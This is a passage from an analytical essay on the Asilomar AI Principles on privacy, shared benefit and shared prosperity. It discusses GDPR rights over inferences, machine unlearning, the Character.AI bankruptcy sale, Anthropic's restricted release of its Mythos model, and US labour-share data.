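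The organisers' examples were about inferences. In *Can We Ensure Privacy in the Era of Big Data?*, Conn (2017) introduced the principle with the much-repeated story that the retailer Target worked out that a teenager was pregnant before her family knew, then asked what would happen if employers could discover people's illnesses from their grocery shopping. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist who signed the list despite "concerns about the wording of many of the principles", supported this one very strongly, arguing that sensors and machine learning leave few limits to what companies and governments can learn about people. That is a reason to control inferences too, which suggests that Weld read the principle broadly or didn't notice how little it literally covers.

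Bartosch and colleagues, a group of German scientists, object that Principle 12 covers data that users generate but not data that others collect about them, and so leaves by far the largest part outside people's control. In that part they include the information that AI produces by linking other data. They also warn about sensors such as surveillance cameras, because people have less chance to withhold what these record than what they disclose themselves. They count the internet of things as a form of disclosure, so they would probably treat a runner's watch differently from a street camera that films the runner. Blue and Hogan later repeated the objection without developing it.

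The objection applies to the two narrower readings but not the broadest, so it shows that the wording is risky, not that every supporter accepted the gap. As a remedy, Bartosch and colleagues want people to have access to all personal data about them. They would also require explicit consent before anyone collects or links that data, and let people have it deleted unless there is an overriding legal reason to keep it.

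They acknowledge a difficulty with deletion. Former employees of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, sued to have data about themselves erased, and lost. A file about a Stasi officer can also be part of the history of the people the officer spied on. Like the note about Tom's knee, it concerns more than one person, so a right for each person to control "their" data doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail.

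### How EU law divides the same data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already uses the broader wording that the German scientists wanted. It defines personal data as any information "relating to" an identified or identifiable person. People can generally ask a company for a copy of their personal data, so Petra could ask for what she typed, what her watch recorded and what the model inferred, and Tom could ask for the note about his knee.

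The GDPR's right to data portability, which lets people take their data to a competitor, is narrower. It covers only data that a person has "provided" and that a company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include observations, such as a heart rate from a wearable device, but not inferences about someone's health. Petra could move her weight, routes and heart rate data to a rival app, but the first company would not have to transfer its conclusion about her illness.

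EU law gives people the right to see a large class of data but to move only a smaller one. Principle 12 applies access, management and control to the same data, so anyone who reads it as giving people the right to see inferences about them must also read it as giving them the right to control those inferences.

The EU's Court of Justice had to interpret even the phrase "relating to". In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal notes in which officials had analysed their cases. The court held that the facts about the applicants in those notes were personal data but the legal analysis was not. The analysis was at most information about how the law applied to an applicant, who could not check its accuracy as they could check a date of birth.

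In *Nowak* (2017), the court took a wider view of personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. But his right to correct inaccurate data did not allow him to change his wrong answers.

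The inference that Petra is probably ill resembles the examiner's comments more than the Dutch officials' legal analysis. It is a judgement about her, and it could affect her insurance or her job, so it is very likely personal data. It is less clear what she could do about it. If a cardiologist finds nothing wrong, the company may reply that "probably" was still a sound estimate given the heartbeat data it had. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in "A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (2019) that EU law gives people much less protection against inferences about them than it gives for data they supply. They proposed requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences before making them.

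The GDPR's definition of personal data is now under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the regulation as part of a package of changes to digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. Under the Commission's definition, information would not be personal data for a company that could not realistically identify the person, even if another company could. The Court of Justice had ruled similarly that September, finding that coded data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient.

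Suppose Petra's app replaces names with codes and sends the heartbeat data to a laboratory that cannot trace it to her. Under the Commission's proposal, the same data would be personal at the app company but not at the laboratory, so Petra could demand a copy only from the app company. Someone who thinks of privacy as limited access might not mind, since the laboratory doesn't know who she is, but someone who thinks of it as control might object that the laboratory could use her data for research she opposes.

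In October 2026 the member states rejected that change to the definition. They agreed to keep the existing one and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or similar markers), according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They were more willing to relax the rules on AI training, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). This negotiating position is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments of their own, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

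### Control after a model has learned from the data

"Access" is the clearest of the three verbs in Principle 12, because a person has access if they receive a readable copy of their data. "Manage" could mean correcting the data, moving it or choosing who sees it. "Control" could mean a veto over any use of the data, or only a right to withdraw it later. EU law mostly provides something weaker than a veto. Companies can use many kinds of personal data without consent if they have another legal ground, though people can often object or ask for deletion.

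Withdrawing data is harder after a company has used it to train a model. Suppose the company trained its heart model on data from a million runners, including Petra, and she asks it to remove hers. During training, the software repeatedly adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The company can quickly delete Petra's file, but it can't delete her heartbeat data from the model in the same way because no single weight contains it.

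The company could retrain the model without Petra's data, which would remove her influence completely but might cost as much as the original training. In "Machine Unlearning" (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a cheaper method. A company divides its data among, say, 20 smaller models and combines their predictions. Only one was trained on Petra's data, so the company retrains just that one, which takes about a twentieth of the work. But each model is trained on less data, which can make the predictions worse, and the company has to set this up before anyone asks to have their data removed.

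Other methods adjust the finished model to weaken the influence of one person's data. They are quicker, but it is hard to prove they have worked. Regulators can go further and make a company delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

A company that deletes Petra's file but keeps the model trained on it would satisfy Principle 12 if control covers only stored records, but not if it also covers what a model has learned from them. The difference matters in practice because models sometimes memorise their training data. In "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from the language model GPT-2, some containing names and phone numbers.

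Even perfect removal would do little to keep Petra's illness private, because a model trained on the other 999,999 runners could still recognise atrial fibrillation in her next heartbeat recording. Principle 12 justifies the right by AI's power to analyse data, and her absence from the training data doesn't protect her from that power. For that protection, she would need control over whether the company runs the model on her data at all.

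### What supporters wanted the right for

All the researchers Conn interviewed strongly agreed with Principle 12, but for different reasons. Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, was concerned with the "persona" that AI creates from data, including someone's personality and emotional make-up. Banavar called a persona "a fundamental right" and wanted control over how AI creates it. This supports the broadest reading, since a persona consists largely of inferences.

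Kay Firth-Butterfield, then an adjunct professor at the University of Texas, said that because data is worth money, people should be able to choose when and how to sell theirs, while others encourage them to share it for public health. Francesca Rossi of IBM emphasized trust more. She said that AI systems need plenty of good data, and that people will resist providing it unless companies protect it and are open about how they use it.

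A company could satisfy all three by asking first, explaining itself, paying people and letting them withdraw. But suppose Petra accepts €200 from an insurer for a permanent right to profile her, and regrets it a year later. The insurer can reasonably insist on the bargain if her data is hers to sell, but if her persona is a fundamental right, she may be no more able to sell it permanently than to sell her vote. Neither Banavar nor Firth-Butterfield discussed such a contract, so they might have agreed about it, but the reasons they gave support different answers.

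Rossi's argument can also conflict with Banavar's. An app might keep data safe and explain exactly what it does, but never delete a profile. If runners trust the app and keep using it, they keep supplying data, so Rossi's practical worry doesn't arise. Banavar could still object that the runners have no control over their personas. Rossi also said that people should have a right to "own their privacy". That may require more than trust, but the argument about the supply of data doesn't explain why.

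### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which runs a service where people chat with artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. The assets included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, as Constantin reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). They also included users' IP addresses and risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. Some people had discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists.

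It is unclear what these users had agreed to. The privacy policy read, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," but it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if somebody bought the business. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous". The company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already seeking a buyer. A chatbot also told users who asked that it would share nothing without their explicit permission.

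In November, a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, signed a contract to buy Character.AI's platform for $10 million. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal required a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent. Character.AI's privacy promises to the buyer would expire when the sale closed.

A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. According to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice, the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data. A privacy analyst had told Smalley in October that a buyer would have to follow the old policy until users agreed to a change. The contract did not exist then, so the attorneys general's account is better evidence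 of what this buyer had accepted.

Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a higher bid, of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". User information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and associated data would not move. The terms may still change because the sale needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. According to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court has also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

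Even the narrowest reading of Principle 12 covers the messages users typed. It covers the IP addresses only if it includes data that people's activity produces, and the risk scores only on the broadest reading. The characters' replies are harder to classify. A model wrote them, but a reply that comforts someone about suicidal thoughts can reveal as much about the user as the message it answers.

The announced terms give users access, since they could still read their chats. If control means a veto, the terms do not provide it, because the chats would go to the buyer whether or not each user agreed. If control means only a right to withdraw, users have it only if the buyer must delete chats on request. The announcement makes a general commitment to "high safety and privacy standards", which is much less definite than a duty to delete.

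The sale could be fairly easy to excuse on Gavison's account. If the old company keeps no copies and the buyer passes nothing on, roughly as many people can read the chats as before. Nissenbaum's test is closer to what the two sides are arguing about. Character.AI argues that the information stays with the same service for the same purpose, and the attorneys general reply that nothing would stop the buyer from using or reselling it for another purpose. A binding limit on later uses would answer much of that complaint, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks users should have a veto.

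It also would not give users the choice that Firth-Butterfield wanted over when and how to make money from their data. Even if the brand, the app and the models are worth nothing, the winning bid comes to roughly $1.70 for each adult US account, and that money would go to the bankrupt company.

The sale also includes the company's models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built them, because the company may have had no legal right to some of the data. Leaving out the minors' accounts keeps their stored chats from the buyer, but if the company trained its models on those chats, the buyer will still get whatever the models learned from them.

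## Shared benefit: what it means to benefit as many people as possible

Principle 14 reads: "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." It gives no way to choose between a small gain for many people and a large gain for a few, and it doesn't explain what makes a wider benefit "possible".

The Shared Benefit principle probably borrows its wording from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up to discuss the benefits and challenges of AI. In the first of its *Tenets*, members promise to "seek to ensure" that AI technologies "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Suleyman's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) introduced the group on 28 September 2016, over three months before the Asilomar conference. The group's website already listed eight tenets by 3 October,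 according to McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016).

McGill's article doesn't quote the first tenet, so the Partnership could have added the phrase later. But the article quotes a tenet about "a culture of cooperation, trust, and openness", and Asilomar's Principle 4 calls for a "culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency". Because both matches are so close and the Asilomar organisers compiled their first draft from existing documents, they very probably took both phrases from the Partnership.

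Unlike the tenet, in which the member companies take on the duty themselves, Principle 14 doesn't specify who has the duty, so a company could endorse it and expect governments or charities to do the work.

### Four ways to count a benefit

Suppose a town has 100 people, and we can measure how well each person's life is going on a scale from 0 to 100. Eighty people are at 50 and twenty are at 10. The town can afford only one of three AI systems.

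Policy A replaces the council's telephone line with a chatbot. The eighty save some time and gain 2 points each, while the twenty, who have no smartphones, lose 1 point each. Policy B pays for a medical system that treats an illness forty of the eighty have, and those forty gain 20 points each. Policy C gives the twenty a tutor and job coach, and they gain 15 points each.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
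|---|---|---|---|
| People who gain | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| People who lose | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total gain in points | 140 | 800 | 300 |
| Final score of the worst off | 9 | 10 | 25 |

On a headcount reading, which is the most literal reading of "as many people as possible", the best policy is the one that helps the most people, which is A. Awkwardly, A would still be the best policy on this reading if the chatbot were so bad that the eighty gained only a hundredth of a point each. They would then gain 0.8 points in total while the twenty lost 20, so the town as a whole would be worse off.

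Someone who wants the largest total gain chooses B. This treats a point as equally valuable whoever receives it, which many people would dispute. If a point matters more to a person at 10 than to a person at 50, C can be the better choice. C is better than B once the poorer group's points count for more than about 2.7 times as much (800 divided by 300).

A third reading puts the worst off first, and so favours C. It can require giving up a much larger total benefit. Even if the tutor gave the twenty only 1 point each, C would still leave the worst off at 11 rather than 10, so the town would have to give up 800 points of medical benefit for 20 points of tutoring.

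Finally, the principle could mean that AI should help many people but make nobody worse off. This reading rules out A. It doesn't settle the choice between B and C, or even require the town to buy anything, so it has to be combined with one of the other readings. It also needs a baseline for judging who is worse off. Compared with today, C harms nobody. But if the town was about to adopt B and switches to C, forty people end up 20 points lower than they would have been.

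Principles 15 and 23 help a little. They refer to "all of humanity" and "all humanity", so the drafters could have used that wording in Principle 14 but chose something weaker. They presumably accepted that some people would not benefit, but it is much less clear whether they accepted that some would be made worse off.

Supporters of the principle slipped back into saying "all" instead of "as many people as possible". In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) introduced the principle by asking how to ensure that "we all benefit". In the same article, the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy wanted AI to benefit and empower "all of humanity".

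### How the participants explained it

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher, took Principle 14 to mean that AI is not a private good. In Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017), he expected some person, company or country to get powerful AI first, and summed up what the principle means for them as "It's not yours." He compared AI to clean water and the atmosphere, and to basic healthcare, which many people think everyone is entitled to whether or not they can pay.

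Greene's point about private goods explains who has a claim to the benefits but not how to divide them, so it doesn't settle which system the town should buy. Greene mentioned John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who both thought that a fair arrangement is one people would choose without knowing who they were going to be. Harsanyi thought people would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average. That favours B, which raises the town's average from 42 to 50, while C raises it only to 45. Rawls thought people would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom, which favours C. He was writing about a society's basic institutions rather than a single purchase, but the same disagreement applies here.

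Susan Craw, an AI researcher, agreed with the principle but stressed that it refers to "technologies" in the plural. Conn quotes Craw as saying that it covers AI technologies "taken as a whole" and does not require any particular technology to benefit lots of people. On this collective reading, the tutoring firm that supplied only one school district did nothing wrong. A company could also rarely violate the principle on its own, because it could always point to what everyone else's AI is doing.

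John Havens, who directed an AI ethics programme at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted to add "issues of wealth, GDP, notwithstanding" to the end of the sentence. Havens explained in Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017) that AI should benefit people whatever they can afford. Havens thought that the pursuit of economic growth favours those who can pay, so the principle was "purely aspirational" without some such addition. The addition would stop the town from choosing B merely because the forty patients could pay for it, but the town could still choose B because the treatment did the most good.

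Havens also suggested that developers could pick ten measures of well-being from sources such as the OECD's Better Life Index and try to improve them. That would make "benefit" much more definite, though developers would still have to decide whether to maximize the average score or the score among the poorest people.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the principles, was more worried. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin objected that the wording implies consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results. Lin warned that consequentialists might approve of torturing a few people if it made the community happier overall. Lin had the same concern about "beneficial" in Principle 1 and wanted the word defined, because it means different things to different people and benefiting everybody is rarely possible.

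Lin is right that the headcount and the total both allow this kind of sacrifice. Policy A is a mild case, in which eighty people gain at the expense of twenty. But Lin treats benefiting the most people and producing the most happiness as the same aim, although they lead to different policies in the town. The wording also doesn't commit its supporters to consequentialism, since someone can want AI to help as many people as possible and also think that developers must respect everyone's rights in doing so.

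Bartosch and colleagues feared that people would understand the common good as merely "the sum of maximized self-interest". They argued that adding up consumers' decisions cannot settle whether a society wants the efficiency that AI brings. For example, every resident of a town might choose a news feed tailored to their own tastes, and the residents might then lose the shared knowledge they need to debate a new hospital. A sum of their individual choices would leave out that loss. The objection has less force against a sum that counts effects on people's lives, because it can include the damage to public debate.

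The German scientists also wanted AI to contribute visibly to reducing inequality. In the town, only C reduces it. The gap between the two groups' average scores starts at 40 points and becomes 43 under A, 50 under B and 25 under C.

Most of these explanations can stand together because they answer different questions. Havens and Greene, for instance, could agree completely. But some of them do exclude one another:

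- Greene and Craw would disagree about an investment fund that builds an extraordinarily powerful model and keeps it for its thirty partners, while free AI tools help everyone else with medicine and schooling. Craw could say that AI as a whole still benefits nearly everybody. Greene would say that the fund is treating a common good as its own.
- Lin and the German scientists both criticise the pursuit of the largest total, but they would disagree about B. It harms nobody, so Lin's objection doesn't apply. It also widens the gap between the two groups, which the German scientists wanted AI to narrow.

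### Benefiting people and giving them power

Principle 14 covers both benefiting people, by making their lives better, and empowering them, by enabling them to do more for themselves. Bartosch and colleagues understand empowerment as strengthening people's capacity to act, with as much self-determination as possible and better access to economic, social and political life.

People can benefit from a technology without being empowered by it, or the reverse. If a government's software works out what each pensioner is owed and pays it automatically, the pensioners benefit but gain no new abilities. A trading program gives an amateur investor new abilities, but the investor may lose their life savings by using them.

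Power is also harder to share than benefit, because some power is relative. A vaccine protects a person even if everyone else has had it too, but if a tenant and a landlord get equally good AI negotiators, neither gains an advantage over the other. Yampolskiy was concerned about this kind of power and warned that early access to better decision-making tools would probably make the rich richer and help dictators stay in office.

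The Chinese text in the bilingual copy of the principles on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website loses the distinction, because it has 惠及和服务, "benefit and serve", where the English has "benefit and empower". A hospital that uses AI to choose the best treatment for its patients, without giving them a say, serves them well but does not empower them. A reader of the Chinese text would have no reason to object to this practice under Principle 14. As with Principle 13, though, this may not be the official translation.

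### Who should get a powerful model

The difference between benefit and power matters most when a developer decides how to release a new model. The developer can publish the model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Or it can keep the weights private and let people use the model only through an interface that the developer controls, which may be open to everyone or only to selected users.

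In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations and did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The recipients were companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to repair flaws before attackers found them.

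Limiting the model to about 50 organisations was close to the worst choice available if Principle 14 means giving its abilities to as many people as possible. Several of those organisations were among the most powerful companies in the world, which is what Yampolskiy had warned about. But it may have been one of the best choices if the principle means benefiting as many people as possible, because someone who has never heard of Mythos benefits when a partner uses it to fix the software on their phone or at their bank.

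Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in making its restrictions look responsible, but a few engineers with a good tool can protect a very large number of people even if the figures are inflated.

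Some people who were not among the trusted partners accepted the arrangement. The software developer Simon Willison, for example, wrote that extra time for security teams was "a reasonable trade-off". On this view, people can reasonably give up some power in return for more safety.

The case for open weights is stronger on "empower". Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that people can adapt open models to their own needs, although they can also remove the guardrails. A clinic could adapt a model to a local language without asking anyone. It could also keep its copy if the developer went bankrupt or a government ordered the service to close. People who use a model through a company's interface depend on the company to keep it running.

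But the same download empowers criminals. Anthropic acknowledged that skills like these can "empower attackers and defenders alike". Principle 14 does not require subtracting the people who lose power when an attacker takes over their computer. A count of the people who can use the model would favour open weights, but it might not if it also included the victims.

How many victims there would have been is a factual question, and there is still little evidence to answer it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that releasing Mythos openly in April would have been more or less fine. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model that Lambert judged to be equally capable, had been available for over a month without much visible harm. But a wave of critical security flaws in widely used software followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026)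 largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened in April. By the time it appeared, defenders had been using Mythos for months, and some of the flaws attackers might have exploited were already gone. If little went wrong after GLM-5.3, that could mean open release was never very dangerous, or that the restricted release had worked.

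A developer can only delay wide access to abilities like these. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's testing centre, similarly found that an open model from June matched the hacking skills of a Claude model from February. So the choice was probably between empowering everyone at once and giving defenders a head start of several months.

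### What limits the possible

Both sides of this argument could say they want to empower as many people as possible, because they can disagree about what "possible" means. Anthropic could have published the weights of Mythos in April, so if "possible" means only that something can be done, the company plainly fell short. Its defence has to be that "possible" means "possible without unacceptable danger", which is a sensible reading but adds a condition that the principle doesn't contain.

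Anthropic cited safety as its reason for limiting access, saying in early June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for the general release of a Mythos-level model. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public could therefore have most of the benefit without the most dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic admitted that Fable would also turn away some legitimate scientists and security workers, at least at first.

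Computing power may be another limit. In late April the White House opposed a plan to give more companies access to Mythos. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives the number as 120, while The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports about 70 additional companies. The figures agree if the 120 includes the roughly 50 organisations that already had access. Officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The company replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

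If computing power really is scarce, serving the most users can again conflict with producing the most benefit. A developer could give a thousand organisations a few questions a day each, or let fifty scan all their software for flaws. The thousand might find very little, while the fifty could make software safer for millions of people.

The law can also limit who benefits. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared that attackers could get around the safeguards. The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said this was the only way to be sure of complying. It also argued that the weakness was minor and that the order had interrupted a service used by hundreds of millions of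 people.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again before it lifted the remaining controls at the end of June. If "as many people as possible" means as many as the law allows, Anthropic satisfied Principle 14 during those two weeks, even though almost nobody could use either model. That result is defensible if the principle is a duty on companies, which have to obey the law. If it also applies to governments, the government has to justify the order, which at first excluded most of the world's people because of their nationality.

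Havens wanted to rule out price as a limit on who benefits. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic told Axios that better performance would lower the overall cost per task, but that is little help to someone who can't afford the task at all. A company could charge less and reach more people, up to the point where it can no longer pay for its computers. "As many as possible" could mean as many as the company can serve without going bankrupt, or as many as it can serve while making the profit its investors expect.

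Some of these limits also depend on how hard a developer tries to remove them. In October, Anthropic opened a larger programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. That required a way to check applicants, and a company can choose how soon to build one and how much to spend on it. Someone who reads Principle 14 as a duty to help everyone whom current safeguards allow would be satisfied with a company that follows its own rules. Someone who thinks developers must also work to make wider access safe would want to know how much the company was spending on that work.

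## Shared prosperity: what is to be shared, with whom and how

Under Principle 15, "the economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly ...". Supporters still have to decide whether people must receive the money or only have a chance to earn it, whether higher living standards are enough, whether the sharing must extend across national borders, and who is obliged to share.

### Outcomes or opportunities

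In *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (Conn, 2017), Guruduth Banavar of IBM Research agreed with the principle but said that the sentence "needs rephrasing" and that the prosperity should be "available as an opportunity to the broadest population".

The change would matter if, for example, a company replaced 1,000 call-centre staff with AI and offered each of them a free course in a better-paid trade. Suppose 300 finish the course and earn more than before, while the other 700, many of whom have small children or little schooling, drop out and end up poorer. The company has satisfied Banavar's wording, because everyone had the opportunity. If the published wording means that people must receive some of the prosperity, the company has left out most of the staff it replaced.

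Conversely, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an equal sum, but let only one company develop or sell AI. Hardly anyone could then build a business with the technology. So Banavar's version isn't just a weaker form of the original.

Banavar may not have noticed the difference. Shortly before suggesting the new wording, he said that "everyone should find their lives changed for the better", which the 700 could quote against the company. It also isn't clear how much help an opportunity has to include. More of the 700 would have finished the course if the company had paid their wages and provided childcare.

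Conn describes the researchers as unanimous that AI must not benefit only a few, but their reasons support different amounts of sharing. Francesca Rossi, also of IBM, connected the principle with the company's work on education and retraining, which fits Banavar's reading. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, was more concerned with results, and complained that eight people, many of them technology pioneers, owned as much wealth as half of humanity. His complaint would hold even if everyone had once had the same chance to become a technology pioneer. Selman wanted to educate people about the causes of inequality first and then let society decide what to do.

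The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that people are more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society, so he saw equality partly as a means to safety. Taken alone, this argument supports sharing only as much as safety requires, and it gives little reason to share with poor people who couldn't do much harm with AI. Bengio also worried about the concentration of wealth and power, so safety was probably not his only reason for wanting equality.

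Roman Yampolskiy expected all jobs, physical and mental, to disappear, which would make shared prosperity "the only chance we have to be provided for". If he is right, the call centre's course is useless even to the 300 who finish it, and an opportunity would have to mean something other than a job, such as a chance to own part of the company. If he is wrong, most people can still provide for themselves, and this argument for sharing is much weaker.

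### Shares or living standards

Suppose AI doubles a country's output from 100 to 200, after inflation. Workers earn 80 instead of 60, and the owners of companies, land and machines get the rest.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 60 | 80 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 120 |
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Workers' share of output | 60% | 40% |

Workers are a third richer, so the country has complied if sharing prosperity means raising living standards. But they would need 120 to keep their 60% share of output, so the country has failed badly if sharing prosperity means maintaining that share.

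The wording also allows a reading between these two. Principle 15 covers only the prosperity that AI creates, which here is the extra 100, and workers got 20 of it. An equal split would have given them 50, for a total of 110. Their share of total output would still have fallen, to 55%, because they started with more than half.

The share reading can leave workers with less money, though a cautious supporter might choose it because workers who keep their share of a growing output also get richer. If the country introduced AI more slowly, output might rise only to 120 and workers' income to 72. They would keep their 60% but have 8 less than under the faster plan. Someone who cares about shares could reply that money also buys political influence and things in short supply. If the owners' income triples, they can outbid everyone else for houses near good schools.

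The total also doesn't show what happens to each worker. Ten workers might have earned 6 each before, while five might earn 16 each afterwards and the other five nothing. Workers as a group would still have 80, but it would be hard to call that prosperity "shared broadly" on any of these readings.

### The prosperity that AI created

The example simply assumed that AI caused all the growth. In practice it is hard to tell. Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, set out seven questions for working out how an AI system changes the demand for labour. One of their cases is a company that replaces its customer-service staff with a chatbot:

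1. Who loses work? Customer-service staff, many of them in the United States, India and the Philippines.
2. Who gains work? Engineers, salespeople and managers, probably in smaller numbers and usually with degrees.
3. Does the company sell more? If it cuts its prices or improves its service, it may, and it may then hire people for other jobs.
4. What happens to its suppliers? It needs fewer desks and less office space, but more of its other supplies if sales grow.
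5. What happens to its competitors? They may lose customers and cut jobs.
6. What happens to businesses whose products go with the company's own? In this case, probably not much.
7. How do wages adjust? The former staff compete for other jobs, which pushes down the pay of unskilled workers, while AI engineers earn more. The company's owners gain as well.

Suppose the company's profits rise by €10 million and a competitor's fall by €4 million. AI has created €10 million if we count only the company, but €6 million if we count both. If customers also save €5 million through lower prices, the total is €11 million, which still leaves out wages. For a real calculation, we would have to compare these figures with what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

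Klinova and Korinek intend their questions to show the direction and rough relative size of the effects, not precise amounts, and they admit that the indirect effects are very uncertain. They also leave out job quality. If AI replaced a million good jobs with 3.5 million precarious ones at equal pay, labour demand would be higher, but it would be hard to say that workers were better off.

A drafter could avoid the problem by deleting "created by AI". Banavar thought the principle should apply to all technology, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Conn that inequality was not "really particular to AI". But supporters would then be promising to share prosperity in general, which some might have refused to do.

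Klinova and Korinek also discuss who should bear the cost of disruption. If companies may freely disrupt the labour market, workers have to retrain and taxpayers have to pay for the safety net. If it is wrong to impose such losses, AI developers have to consider jobs when they decide what to build. Klinova and Korinek favour giving developers more of the responsibility. A developer could help share prosperity without giving any money away, for example by building tools that make low-paid workers more valuable to employers.

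### Labour's share in the United States

The American figures look a little like the example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output in nonfarm businesses at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Workers were still slightly better off per hour worked, because hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. But the Bureau had first estimated that real hourly pay fell by 0.1% in the year to the second quarter, so conclusions about living standards can change within months.

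Another official measure is lower still. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), pay and benefits fell below half of gross domestic income, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share that low. This measure covers the whole economy and counts only what employees receive, while the Bureau's measure also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

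These numbers don't by themselves show that AI has taken income from workers, partly because the fall began long before the AI boom. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, shows the labor share at around 63% in the late twentieth century and falling from the early 2000s. The decline after the pandemic closely resembles those after earlier recessions, and it came from changes within industries rather than a shift towards industries that employ few people.

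The economist Gregory Daco thinks that the recent productivity gains largely predate AI too. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Garga and Olivei (2026), in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, did find that technology played some role in the recent fall in labor's share of income, but technology includes much more than AI.

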